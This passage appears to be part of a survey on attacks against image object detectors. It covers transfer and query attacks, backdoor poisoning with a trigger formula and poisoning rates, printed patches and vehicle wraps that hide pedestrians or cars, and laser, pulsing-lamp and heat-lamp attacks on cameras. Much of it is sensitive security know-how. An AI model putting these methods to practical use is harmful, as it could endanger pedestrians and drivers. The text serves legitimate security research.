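Detectors without a suppression step avoid this delay, but the software that runs after them may still be slowed. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors followed by a tracker, the program that links detections of the same object from one image to the next. A tracker typically compares every new detection with every object it is already following, and it keeps false objects on its list for several images, so the work can accumulate. The detectors' speed stayed within 1 per cent of normal on a small computer of the type used in robots and vehicles. With a budget of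 8 brightness levels and the common tracker ByteTrack, total processing time rose by between 9 and 47 per cent, but the system still finished every image within 33 milliseconds. The delay became severe only with a budget of 32 levels, when processing with another tracker took up to 13.5 times as long as normal and missed every deadline. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the detector. Removing suppression therefore moves the weak point to the tracker, where it is considerably harder to exploit with an inconspicuous change.

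### Attacks without the model's parameters

An attacker who lacks the model's parameters cannot compute the gradient directly. If the system accepts images and returns scores, the attacker can try changes and keep those that move the scores the right way. The one-pixel attack is an extreme example. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that most versions use differential evolution, a search method that maintains a set of candidate changes (here a pixel position and a colour), combines them into new ones, and keeps those that score better. This research mostly concerns classifiers, and one pixel matters more in a small image. A detector with many boxes on the same pedestrian would probably be much harder to fool this way.

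Gu, Gao and colleagues describe an attack that collects reusable fragments and assembles them into images full of phantom objects. It worked on Google's commercial image-recognition service without knowledge of the model, and the queries cost less than a dollar per image.

Transfer attacks need no access to the target model, but early ones worked poorly. Xie and colleagues built a pattern on one Faster R-CNN and tested it on another with the same architecture but more training data, and the second model's mAP fell from 61.1 to 22.2. Against a Faster R-CNN with a different feature network, the same pattern only reduced mAP from 69.1 to 66.0. Adding together patterns from four networks worked better, reducing a fifth network's mAP from 80.2 to 64.5. Later attacks build on this by using several surrogate models at once.

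An attack can be much less effective even against another implementation of the same design. Winter and colleagues tested TOG's hiding images on two implementations of YOLOv3. The mAP of the one used to create the images fell from 78.7 to 17.2, while the other's fell only from 75.8 to 66.9. Newer methods transfer better between detectors. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, images built on a large YOLOv8 model had a success rate of 80 per cent against Faster R-CNN and 74 per cent against a detector based on the Swin Transformer, compared with 16 per cent for Dense Adversary Generation. These success rates are hard to compare with the mAP figures because one measure can't be converted into the other.

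### Four attacks under one set of rules

To make attacks comparable, Winter and colleagues ran four of them (OSFD, EBAD, CAA and Phantom Sponges) on seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on the same PASCAL VOC images. OSFD distorts the features that a surrogate model relies on most, and aims only to make the output wrong. EBAD and CAA are mislabelling attacks that use several surrogates. EBAD adjusts how much each surrogate contributes by querying a victim model, while CAA exploits the model's learned associations between objects that appear together.

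Besides mAP, the researchers used two scores meant to separate errors of location from errors of class. For the location score, they merged all classes into one before computing average precision, so wrong labels don't lower it. The class score is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. Missed objects therefore lower it too, so the separation is incomplete. Against YOLOv3, EBAD reduced the location score by 19.5 per cent and the class score by 51.0 per cent, as one would expect of a mislabelling attack. OSFD reduced them by 93.5 and 70.2 per cent.

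The table shows what percentage of its normal mAP each detector lost. The model in brackets is the one used to build the attack. EBAD's surrogates were YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, so its results against those two are white-box.

| Detector | EBAD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | Phantom Sponges (YOLOv3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
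| YOLOX | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DETR | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| DINO | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

DINO in this table is a transformer detector, unrelated to the general-purpose vision model DINOv2. The conclusion that current attacks transfer poorly to transformers rests mainly on DINO's low losses.

OSFD was the strongest attack overall, but it took 44 seconds per image. EBAD took 17 seconds and CAA took 84, so all three are better suited to images prepared in advance than to live video.

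The benchmark also showed that perturbation budgets are not comparable between attacks. EBAD's ε limits the total change to a pixel, while CAA's limits the change per round. OSFD, with a nominal limit of 5 brightness levels, changed some values by 7. Even the largest change actually made was a poor guide to what people would notice. On a scale of visual difference that uses a neural network's features to approximate human judgement, OSFD's changes of up to 7 levels scored 0.19, while EBAD's changes of up to 10 scored 0.11.

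### Are transformer detectors safer?

The benchmark can't isolate the effect of a detector's architecture on its resistance to attack. DINO's results suggest that transformer detectors might be more resistant, but DETR is also a transformer detector, and OSFD reduced its mAP by about 90 per cent. EBAD reduced the mAP of YOLOX, which is not a transformer, by only 12.1 per cent. DINO also differs from most of the other detectors in its large feature network and its higher accuracy on ordinary images.

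An attack's effect also depends on the model it was built on. Winter and colleagues tested DINO only with attacks built on other models. The most damaging came from a version of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, whose feature network was a small Swin Transformer. It caused a 40.2 per cent loss, although their discussion quotes only the 27.3 per cent loss. DINO's feature network was a large Swin Transformer, and this similarity fits the explanation that attacks transfer between models that have learned the same fragile features.

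Attacks designed for transformers do far more damage. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduced AFOG, which learns where changes to an image will do the most harm and concentrates them there, and tested it on twelve transformer detectors. With changes limited to 8 brightness levels and ten rounds, AFOG reduced scores on COCO's stricter measure from 42.1 to 4.1 mAP for DETR and from 56.8 to 7.3 for the large version of DINO.

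Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, did still more damage with the same budget by targeting attention, the mechanism that distinguishes transformers from other networks. Through attention, each position in the image collects information from other positions in proportion to the weights it gives them. In one version of the attack, the pattern pushes the weights at every detected object towards equality, so that each object's position receives the same average of the whole image instead of the details it needs. The loss contains no detection terms. DETR fell to 0.97 mAP. DINO fell to 1.44 under a variant that reverses the order of the weights, so that each position draws most on the positions that would normally have the least weight. Random noise of the same size left the two detectors at 39.9 and 56.2. Even a detector with over a billion parameters fell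 from 62.1 to 11.6.

Jayasundara and colleagues also compiled results for older attacks developed on other models. These attacks left DINO with 42.3 to 50.7 mAP, despite budgets twice as large, which agrees with the benchmark. Attacks transferred much better between transformers. Patterns built on DETR reduced a smaller DINO's mAP from 49.2 to 12.2, and patterns built on that DINO reduced DETR's from 42.1 to 12.4. Both detectors used the same type of feature network, which may have helped the attacks transfer.

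Patch attacks produced similar results. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, Alam and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors with deformable attention, in which each position reads from only a few places. One patch redirected the attention of nearby positions to a second patch containing the adversarial pattern, and average precision (AP) on COCO fell to zero. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports AP for people after white-box hiding patches were used against 11 undefended detectors. Deformable DETR, the only transformer in the group, had the lowest AP at 4.56, compared with 14.66 for CenterNet, 46.37 for Faster R-CNN and 65.14 for YOLOv7. One transformer is too few to show that the whole family is weaker, particularly as CenterNet, which is not a transformer, also scored low.

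Resizing an image altered by AFOG can weaken the attack. Winter and colleagues found that AFOG reduced DETR to 13.2 mAP at the image size the attack used, but that DETR recovered to 66.6 mAP when they resized the altered images to their original dimensions. Resizing may therefore weaken an attack on a stored file, but it does not affect an attacker who can edit the image just before it enters the network.

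The evidence doesn't support choosing a transformer for its security. DINO resisted attacks built on other models, but that protection lasts only until attackers use a suitable surrogate model.

### Planting a backdoor in training

An attacker who can influence a detector's training can plant a backdoor in it instead of computing a pattern for the finished model. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated this in BadNets with a road-sign recogniser that worked normally except that it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network to recognise another country's signs, so a developer who adapts a downloaded model to new data can't assume that retraining will remove a backdoor.

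*DETOUR* (2026) sets out the usual recipe for detectors. The attacker chooses a share of the training images, the poisoning rate, and inserts a trigger into each:

*x*′ = *x* × (1 − *m*) + *t* × *m*

Here *x* is the original image, *t* is the trigger pattern, and *m* is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The attacker also changes the labels. Deleting an object's box trains the detector to miss objects near the trigger, adding a box trains it to report objects that aren't there, and changing the class trains it to mislabel objects. The detector learns these errors through ordinary training because the trigger reliably predicts the attacker's labels. Accuracy on images without the trigger can stay normal, so a standard accuracy test can miss the backdoor.

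*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a method of finding backdoors on 288 object detectors, 216 of which had a backdoor. The backdoors made 72 detectors mislabel objects, 72 miss objects and 72 detect objects that were not there. The triggers varied in pattern, size and position.

Estimates of how much data an attacker must poison differ widely. The trigger in *CIS-BA* (2025) was an ordinary scene, a person holding an umbrella overhead. On one test video with YOLOv3, the attack's success rate rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off above 0.9 per cent, while detection in scenes without the trigger remained stable. *BadDet+* (2026) reports much less success with photographs of traffic signs and triggers in random positions. Poisoning the data alone did not produce effective backdoors for hiding objects across the detectors tested,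 whatever the rate. An established mislabelling method worked only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only at poisoning rates above 50 per cent.

In a collection of 10,000 images, these thresholds would be about 90 images and more than 5,000. An outsider could plausibly slip 90 photographs into a collection gathered from the internet, but replacing half of it would require control of the whole collection. Neither figure is a general threshold, because the experiments differ in detector, trigger and test images. *BadDet+* also warns that methods define the poisoning rate differently. The lower figure comes from one older detector and one video, so it is weak evidence about current products.

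An attacker can plant a backdoor more dependably by supplying a finished model than by poisoning training data alone. *BadDet+* concludes that backdoors that hide objects from a detector require changes to the training process, which whoever trains and publishes a model controls completely.

Backdoors can also slow detectors. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe one that floods non-maximum suppression with candidates whenever the trigger appears. They also describe an attack that needs no access to training and uses a hardware fault to flip individual bits of a model's parameters in memory. Flipping 31 bits was enough to slow a detector by up to a factor of 20.

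## Field experiments with printed patches, clothing, signs and vehicle wraps

A printed pattern has to work despite changes that an edited image file never undergoes. The printer shifts the colours, the camera blurs fine detail, and the pattern changes size and shape in the image as the camera moves.

### What the optimisation has to allow for

Most of these experiments start from some version of the same objective. To hide an object, a program looks for the pattern *p* that minimises

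average of *S*(*x*, *p*, *t*) over *x* and *t* + λ₁ × *V*(*p*) + λ₂ × *C*(*p*)

Here *x* is a photograph containing the object, and *t* is a random set of viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and brightness. The program pastes *p* into *x* as *p* would look under those conditions, and *S* is the detector's confidence that the object is there. *V* measures how rough the pattern is, *C* penalises colours that print badly, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

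Researchers call this averaging Expectation over Transformation. It favours patterns that work fairly well from every viewpoint over patterns that work very well from only one. Suppose one pattern cuts a pedestrian's score to 0.1 from the front but leaves it at 0.9 from either side, for an average of 0.63, while another cuts it to 0.4 from all three directions. The optimisation selects the second pattern because its average is lower, and that pattern keeps the pedestrian below a threshold of 0.5 in every view.

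The usual measure of roughness is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of ten pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1) has a total variation of 9, while a gradual change from black to white has a total variation of 1. From a few metres away, a camera would blur the alternating row into grey, and any effect that depended on it would disappear. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tested a camouflage pattern on a simulated car. When they removed the smoothness term, the success rate against convolutional detectors not used in the optimisation fell from 82.1 to 67.9 per cent.

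Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, combine a smoothness constraint with two constraints on colour. One penalises an average brightness far from the middle of the range, because very dark or very bright patches are hard to print. The other penalises too little variation, because an almost uniform patch would have little effect.

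They also extend *S* so that, besides lowering the confidence of boxes labelled "person", the patch is meant to move those boxes away from the real person and reduce the overlap between high-scoring boxes. They say the overlap term is meant to make non-maximum suppression delete more boxes. This is puzzling, because suppression deletes overlapping boxes, so reducing the overlap should leave more of them. The term also lowers the boxes' scores, which may be why the attack was weaker without it.

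### Stop signs

According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues argued in 2017, based on experiments, that physical attacks would rarely survive realistic changes of view, but other groups soon produced attacks that did.

The best-known experiments came from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They optimised their alterations over photographs of stop signs in different conditions, then tested them in a laboratory and later from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how they tried both a full-size poster laid over the sign and a few stickers on parts of it. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the model gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from the vehicle. In one laboratory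 example, the label was "Speed Limit 45".

However, the model was a classifier, so it did not have to find the sign in the scene. Three months later, Lu and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017).

The claim that detectors were not "currently" fooled by adversarial stop signs stood for about six months. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) then presented altered stop signs designed specifically for Faster R-CNN. The pattern had to mislead the detector in many boxes of different sizes at once. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the optimisation included simulated changes in brightness, perspective, rotation, proportions and sign size. Faster R-CNN consistently misclassified the resulting signs as other objects.

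Both results can be true. The earlier signs failed to fool detectors because nobody had designed them for that purpose, so their failure was weak evidence that detectors were safe.

### Hiding people

In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé extended the attacks from signs to people with a printed patch 40 centimetres square. A person who held it in front of their torso could go undetected by YOLOv2. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that the patch lowered average precision for people from 100 to 25.5. The starting score is 100 because researchers in this area treat the detector's own output on unaltered photographs as the correct answer. This method requires the same photograph with and without the patch, so the 25.5 comes from digitally added patches and does not measure how often people holding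 a printed patch avoid detection.

Clothing adds another difficulty because cloth folds as the wearer moves. One group designing an adversarial T-shirt therefore added simulated wrinkles to the viewing conditions, and other groups covered the whole garment with a pattern.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, argue that mAP, the usual score, overstates the danger of such patterns. If a patch makes the detector draw a box around only the upper half of a pedestrian, the overlap with the correct box may fall below the required 0.5, and mAP counts the pedestrian as missed, although a car would still brake. A patch can also break one good box into several poor ones, and mAP counts each as a false detection. Cao and colleagues instead count an attack on an image as successful only if at least one pedestrian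 has no box touching them.

Attacks can rank differently on the two measures. A patch built on YOLOv2 reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 32.2, while one built on SSD with the same method reduced it only to 37.4. However, the SSD patch completely hid a pedestrian in 55.7 per cent of images, compared with 36.2 per cent for the YOLOv2 patch.

The table shows the percentage of images in which older patterns and Cao and colleagues' patch, P3A, hid a pedestrian by this stricter measure. The percentages are averages over eight image collections, seven of them from driving. Every optimised pattern in the table was built on YOLOv2, so the other columns show how well the patterns transfer to other detectors.

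| Pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.4 | 17.0 | 22.1 | 23.1 |
| Hand-held patch (2019) | 21.9 | 26.8 | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| T-shirt | 24.0 | 39.8 | 30.5 | 44.9 |
| Clothing texture | 24.1 | 36.2 | 28.1 | 39.6 |
| P3A | 71.3 | 50.2 | 35.7 | 47.5 |

In the noise row, a meaningless square on every pedestrian hides at least one person in about a fifth of the images, so P3A's real gain against YOLOv5 is closer to 14 percentage points than to 36. An image counts as a success if the detector misses one person, which makes success easier in crowded images. Cao and colleagues pasted the patterns into photographs, so the clothing rows don't measure how a garment performs on a moving body.

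The test of P3A with a real printed patch was small. A car approached a standing person at about 7 kilometres an hour, from 20 metres away, while a phone inside the car filmed the person, who faced the camera with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest. When the sheet was blank, YOLOv4-tiny detected the person with a confidence above 0.9. When P3A was printed on the sheet, the detector stopped detecting the person when the car was about 4 metres away and did not detect them again before the car reached them. The gap lasted 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the 2019 patch and 0.3 for T-SEA, a more recent patch on which P3A builds.

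At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers the last 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds. Braking that late would barely help, so the pedestrian's safety would depend on the detector's earlier output. The patch seems more dangerous around slow vehicles, such as a parking car or a delivery robot, than in traffic at normal speed.

Yan and colleagues tested their patch at even shorter range. They printed it 24 centimetres square and filmed people wearing it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. The patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5, and best when the person faced the camera. They describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but many cameras on buildings and street poles are much further from the people they film.

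Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, built one patch using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, hoping it would exploit weaknesses that other detectors share. They pasted it onto the centre of each object in COCO photographs and compared it with plain squares, which separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object. SSD, which they had not used to build the patch, scored 52.1 mAP with white squares and 32.1 with the patch. They also filmed printed patches on vehicles and people, but they show examples rather than success rates.

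### Patches found by queries alone

Designing most of these patches requires access to the internals of at least one detector. MohajerAnsari and colleagues used only the scores that a detector returns. Their program chooses a place for a small patch, tries random variations of the pattern, and adjusts the pattern towards those that lower the score. If the score stops falling, it enlarges the patch. An attack succeeds if the score of the most confident class in the original image falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below.

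| Detector | Success (%) | Median patch size (% of image) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7 | 0.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 77.5 | 8.3 |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1 | 8.3 |

These results come from digital tests, and each patch is built for one photograph. A patch covering 8 per cent of the image can also hide much of a small object, which may explain part of the effect.

The paper gives the median number of queries for YOLOv5 as 49 in one place and 1,079 in another. The figures are consistent if 49 is the number of rounds and each round takes 22 queries, with one more query at the start (49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079). The same arithmetic fits the two figures for Faster R-CNN, 8 and 177. The larger numbers are therefore safer to quote, and an attacker could still send that many queries to an online service in minutes. A passer-by can't read scores from a car's detector, so this attack is a greater concern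 for online services and for devices that an attacker can buy and take apart.

The physical trial used one printed patch on a bottle that YOLOv5 normally detected with a confidence above 0.90. With the patch on, YOLOv5 detected a chair from 40 centimetres and a television from 50 centimetres at a slight angle. When the researchers moved the patch to two other bottles, YOLOv5 still detected a bottle both times, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. These four photographs are too few to estimate a success rate.

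### Vehicle wraps and road paintings

A flat patch on a car is invisible from most directions, so researchers who want to hide vehicles from detectors cover the whole body with a pattern. They render the car from many viewpoints in a simulator and adjust the pattern until the detector's score falls for most of those viewpoints.

Liu and colleagues designed their camouflage using four detectors at once, choosing ones that respond to different features. They printed it on film and wrapped it around a 1:18 scale model car. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in detecting the car fell below 50 per cent.

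| Detectors attacked | In simulation (%) | On the model car (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to build the pattern | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Other convolutional detectors | 82.1 | 72.8 |
| Other transformer detectors | 80.0 | 70.6 |

The loss of about 10 percentage points is a rare direct measure of the gap between simulated and printed patterns. The gap is probably larger for a real car in traffic, because a toy-sized car is easier to wrap neatly and light evenly. The pattern did slightly better against unfamiliar detectors than against the four it was built on. This suggests that those four were harder to fool, not that keeping a detector secret makes it weaker.

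Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, wrapped a full-size Audi in a pattern meant to fool detectors that merge images from six cameras into a single overhead map of the surroundings. They optimised the pattern to make this map match one of the same scene without the car, so that the detector would treat the car's position as empty road. A car fills only about 3 per cent of the map. The pattern had almost no effect when they compared whole maps, and it worked only once they limited the comparison to the area around the car.

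They filmed the Audi in normal paint, in an older camouflage called CNCA and in their own camouflage, collecting 150 samples of each from various distances and directions. The success rate is the share of normal-paint detections that disappeared under the camouflage.

| Detector | CNCA (%) | Lyu and colleagues' pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to build the pattern) | 30.0 | 49.6 |
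| BEVFormer-small | 29.5 | 47.0 |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0 | 42.1 |

This is the strongest physical evidence among these recent studies, because it combines a real car, several cameras and detectors the attacker did not use. But its definition of success has the weakness that Cao and colleagues criticise. A box counts only if its overlap with the car is at least 0.5, so some "hidden" cars may have had a misplaced box that would still have made a vehicle slow down.

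Painting the road can produce an appearing attack. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) stretched a picture of a vehicle along the ground so that it looked upright from the position of an approaching car's camera, a technique used by pavement artists. The attack is limited because a flat painting cannot look as tall as the camera's height above the road. In a driving simulator, detectors began to report the false vehicle within 10 metres and did so in every frame at 7 to 8 metres in good weather. At 30 to 40 miles an hour, that leaves about half a second, so the likely result is hard braking. They did not test a painting on a real road.

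### Distance, angle, light and size

Distance matters mainly because it determines how many pixels the pattern fills. If a camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and spans 90 degrees, an A4 sheet 21 centimetres wide covers about 34 pixels at 4 metres and about 7 at 20 metres, which is too few to show much of any pattern. Cao and colleagues found that patches built on photographs about 600 pixels wide did poorly on driving images at least twice as wide, in which pedestrians fill a smaller part of the scene.

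The detector gets worse with distance, so the attack's effect doesn't simply fade. In simulation, Lyu and colleagues measured average precision for the camouflaged car at four distances; a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Distance | 10 m | 15 m | 25 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.157 | 0.310 | 0.333 | 0.211 |

They suggest that the pattern's fine detail gets lost as the car moves away, and that at 40 metres the detector struggles to detect any car. The averages also leave out large differences between viewpoints. From one direction, the camouflaged car scored 0.641 at 15 metres and 0.001 at 40 metres. The normally painted car averaged 0.618 over all positions, so the camouflage may have had no effect at 15 metres from that side.

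The effect of a wrap, like that of a patch, depends on the viewing angle. Liu and colleagues found that camouflage worked best when the simulated camera showed the front, rear or roof of the car. Most older patterns became much weaker from the side at ground level, which is how a driver sees a car crossing a junction. Their own pattern weakened the least. They randomly blanked out parts of it during optimisation, which prevents the effect from depending on a few small areas.

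There is less evidence on light, and most of it comes from simulators. Shuvo and Hossain measured the road painting's success between 3 and 9 metres as a fraction of the maximum possible. The result was 0.71 in sun or cloud, 0.63 at night and 0.56 in rain, which adds reflections. Results varied more between detectors, from 0.71 for Faster R-CNN to 0.27 for RetinaNet.

Larger patches are more reliable but easier to notice. On images 416 pixels wide, MohajerAnsari and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in 48.2 per cent of cases with a fixed patch 80 pixels wide and in 71.1 per cent with one 160 pixels wide.

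### Strength and concealment

The most effective patches tend to be garish, and a guard might well stop someone carrying one. Some researchers therefore restrict the optimisation to patterns that resemble ordinary pictures, often using an image generator. In principle this can make the patch less effective, since the best pattern in a restricted set can't score better on the objective than the best pattern overall.

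Test results are less consistent than the principle suggests. Yan and colleagues compared NAP, a natural-looking patch, with the 2019 patch on eight detectors, using photographs from the INRIA dataset. NAP was weaker on all eight. YOLOv3, for example, kept 34.9 mAP against NAP and 13.9 against the 2019 patch. Cao and colleagues, using other datasets, found NAP stronger on all eight detectors they tested. But in their test from the moving car, NAP was weaker than the 2019 patch, hiding the pedestrian for at most 0.17 seconds.

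A possible explanation is that a restriction also stops the optimisation from exploiting quirks of the training photographs, which helps the patch work on unfamiliar images. The smoothness term seems to work similarly. A mild restriction may barely reduce an attack's success. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues added a penalty for conspicuous patches, success against YOLOv5 was 78.4 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent without it.

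### Single frames and open models

Most of these success rates count single images, but a vehicle's camera records a sequence. In Eykholt and colleagues' test from a vehicle, 15.2 per cent of frames did not produce the intended wrong label. At 30 frames a second, that would be four or five frames every second. A car might still recognise the sign, depending on how its software combines frames, which can't be determined by testing the model alone. Cao and colleagues report the length of the longest gap in detection, which is more informative because a tracker can bridge a gap of a few frames but probably not one of two seconds.

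The detectors in these experiments are published models, which a manufacturer may have retrained, combined with radar or a map, or replaced. None of the experiments measured whether a vehicle failed to stop. Even the altered stop sign, the oldest of the attacks, has to be tested again in a complete vehicle before its success rate is a good guide to danger on the road.

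## Experiments with light, sound and tampering at the sensor

A printed patch changes the scene in front of the camera, but an attacker can also make the camera record the scene wrongly. Researchers have attacked the lens, the timed exposure of the sensor, the stabiliser that some cameras use to correct for shaking, the circuits that carry the signal, the processor that adjusts brightness and contrast, and the comparison of two images that some systems use to estimate distance. The studies of lasers and heat mostly concern detection itself. Those of scratches and striped patterns mostly concern the estimated distance to an object, which can be wrong even when the detector finds and names the object correctly.

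### Scratches and tape on the lens

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies small scratches on a camera lens or its protective cover. A scratch scatters light from a compact bright source, such as a headlight, into a long streak. A single image doesn't determine distance, so models that estimate depth from one camera rely on learned cues such as outlines, shading and the point where an object meets the ground. A streak across a car disturbs these cues. On images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the scratches made vehicles seem up to 32 per cent closer or 36 per cent farther away. The errors carried over to 3D object detection. Scratched acrylic and glass covers also caused substantial depth errors on a real camera.

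To make the scratch, the attacker needs a few unattended moments with the camera, such as when the car is parked, and a rough knowledge of its optics. They don't need to be present afterwards, but the scratch affects only that vehicle, and only when a bright source appears in a suitable position. Earlier researchers put translucent printed stickers on lenses to mislead classifiers and ordinary detectors. A sticker marks every image and looks like tampering, unlike a scratch, which looks like wear.

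Tape can interfere with lidar as well as cameras. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack that researchers from Munich presented at the USENIX VehicleSec conference. The attacker has to stick a specific tape over the sensor, but both kinds of sensor are accessible from outside the car and owners rarely inspect them. Laskov gives no measurements of how badly the tape interferes with either sensor.

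### Light aimed at the camera

The simplest light attack overloads the sensor. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test in which a shop-bought laser rangefinder beside a real stop sign shone into a camera 10 metres away. The detector missed the sign and labelled a building as a train. It found the sign again when the camera used high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges short and long exposures to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. The test covered a single scene, so it cannot show how often the effect would occur.

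Other attacks manipulate the light that reaches the camera. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) presents a way to project patterns into a camera from a distance, using reflections inside the lens and the camera's automatic exposure to create false objects or alter real ones. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the beam*, found that a fixed laser could disrupt detection without the constant adjustment that earlier laser attacks required. Zimmer (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, reports an attack that costs less than 50 dollars and takes a few tens of seconds to set up.

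HDR helped against the steady laser, but it also creates a new vulnerability. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed a pulsing lamp at cameras that take their HDR exposures one after another. The camera's software is designed for constant lighting, but the pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so it merges mismatched images. The attacker needs a clear line of sight but no access to the camera, no knowledge of its software and no exact synchronisation.

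They tested seven cameras indoors with a small lamp 2 metres away, and the results varied widely. Half the frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and a third on a Wyze security camera were at least 80 per cent darker than under a steady light of matching brightness. Several other cameras produced brighter images. A camera without HDR switched on also produced many darker frames, although few were extremely dark, so HDR's merging of exposures doesn't explain all of the darkening.

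Comparing the attack with steady light exaggerates how much it darkens the image. The Wyze camera's median brightness was 11.2 in the unlit scene, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the attack's pulsing light, so the attack left the image only slightly darker than an ordinary night-time picture. Still, the camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials of the attack, and never did so under steady or randomly flashing light.

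The eighth device was a comma 3X running the OpenPilot driver-assistance software, in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres in front. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50 per cent darker than normal in 23 per cent of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter and the image filled with glare. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when something blocked it, but under attack it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal state, and they say the test does not establish a failure of detection, planning or control.

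The attack's short range reduces the danger to moving cars. In simulations with a stronger lamp, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and was slight in daylight. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds. A fixed security camera at night seems a much easier target.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

An image stabiliser uses motion sensors to measure shaking and compensate for it. In an attack called Poltergeist, Ji and colleagues used sound to make these sensors register movement that was not happening, so the stabiliser blurred a steady image. A transmitted electromagnetic signal can also interfere with the circuits between the image sensor and the processor, corrupting the image data and leaving coloured strips across the picture.

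In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) imitated both attacks in the driving simulator CARLA by blurring or striping the camera images of two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser. They also tried a digital attack that adds phantom objects. Their driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation. A system that completes 80 per cent of the route and hits two vehicles, at a penalty of 0.6 each, scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 28.8. The largest drop in score across all three attacks was 99 per cent, but that figure may not apply to sound or interference. Because the simulation involved no loudspeaker or transmitter, it doesn't show what equipment an attacker would need or how close they would have to be.

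### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, which helps a vehicle find pedestrians in darkness or fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) deceived three such cameras with a $20 heat lamp made for reptile tanks. People cannot see the lamp's radiation, and the attacker doesn't need to touch the camera.

To hide a pedestrian, the lamp exploits the way the camera sets contrast. A thermal sensor distinguishes thousands of levels, which the processor compresses to 256. It normally gives extra contrast to the levels that need it, but when temperatures in the scene vary widely it can fall back on plain scaling:

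output = α × 255 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Here the minimum and maximum come from the whole image, and α is a constant for the camera. Suppose α is 1, the coldest point has a value of 6,000, a pedestrian 7,200 and the warmest point 7,600. The pedestrian's output is 255 × 1,200 / 1,600 ≈ 191. If a lamp raises the maximum to 16,000, the pedestrian's output falls to 255 × 1,200 / 10,000 ≈ 31. The pedestrian fades into the background wherever the lamp appears in the image.

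The lamp can create a false pedestrian by exploiting the camera's calibration. Thermal pixels drift, so the camera regularly estimates the drift and subtracts it. If a hot, human-shaped object stays in view, the camera includes some of its heat in the drift estimate and keeps subtracting it after the object has gone. This leaves a human-shaped mark that can last for minutes. The table gives results for both attacks from a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, with ranges covering three detectors.

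| Thermal camera | Real pedestrian missed (%) | False pedestrian reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
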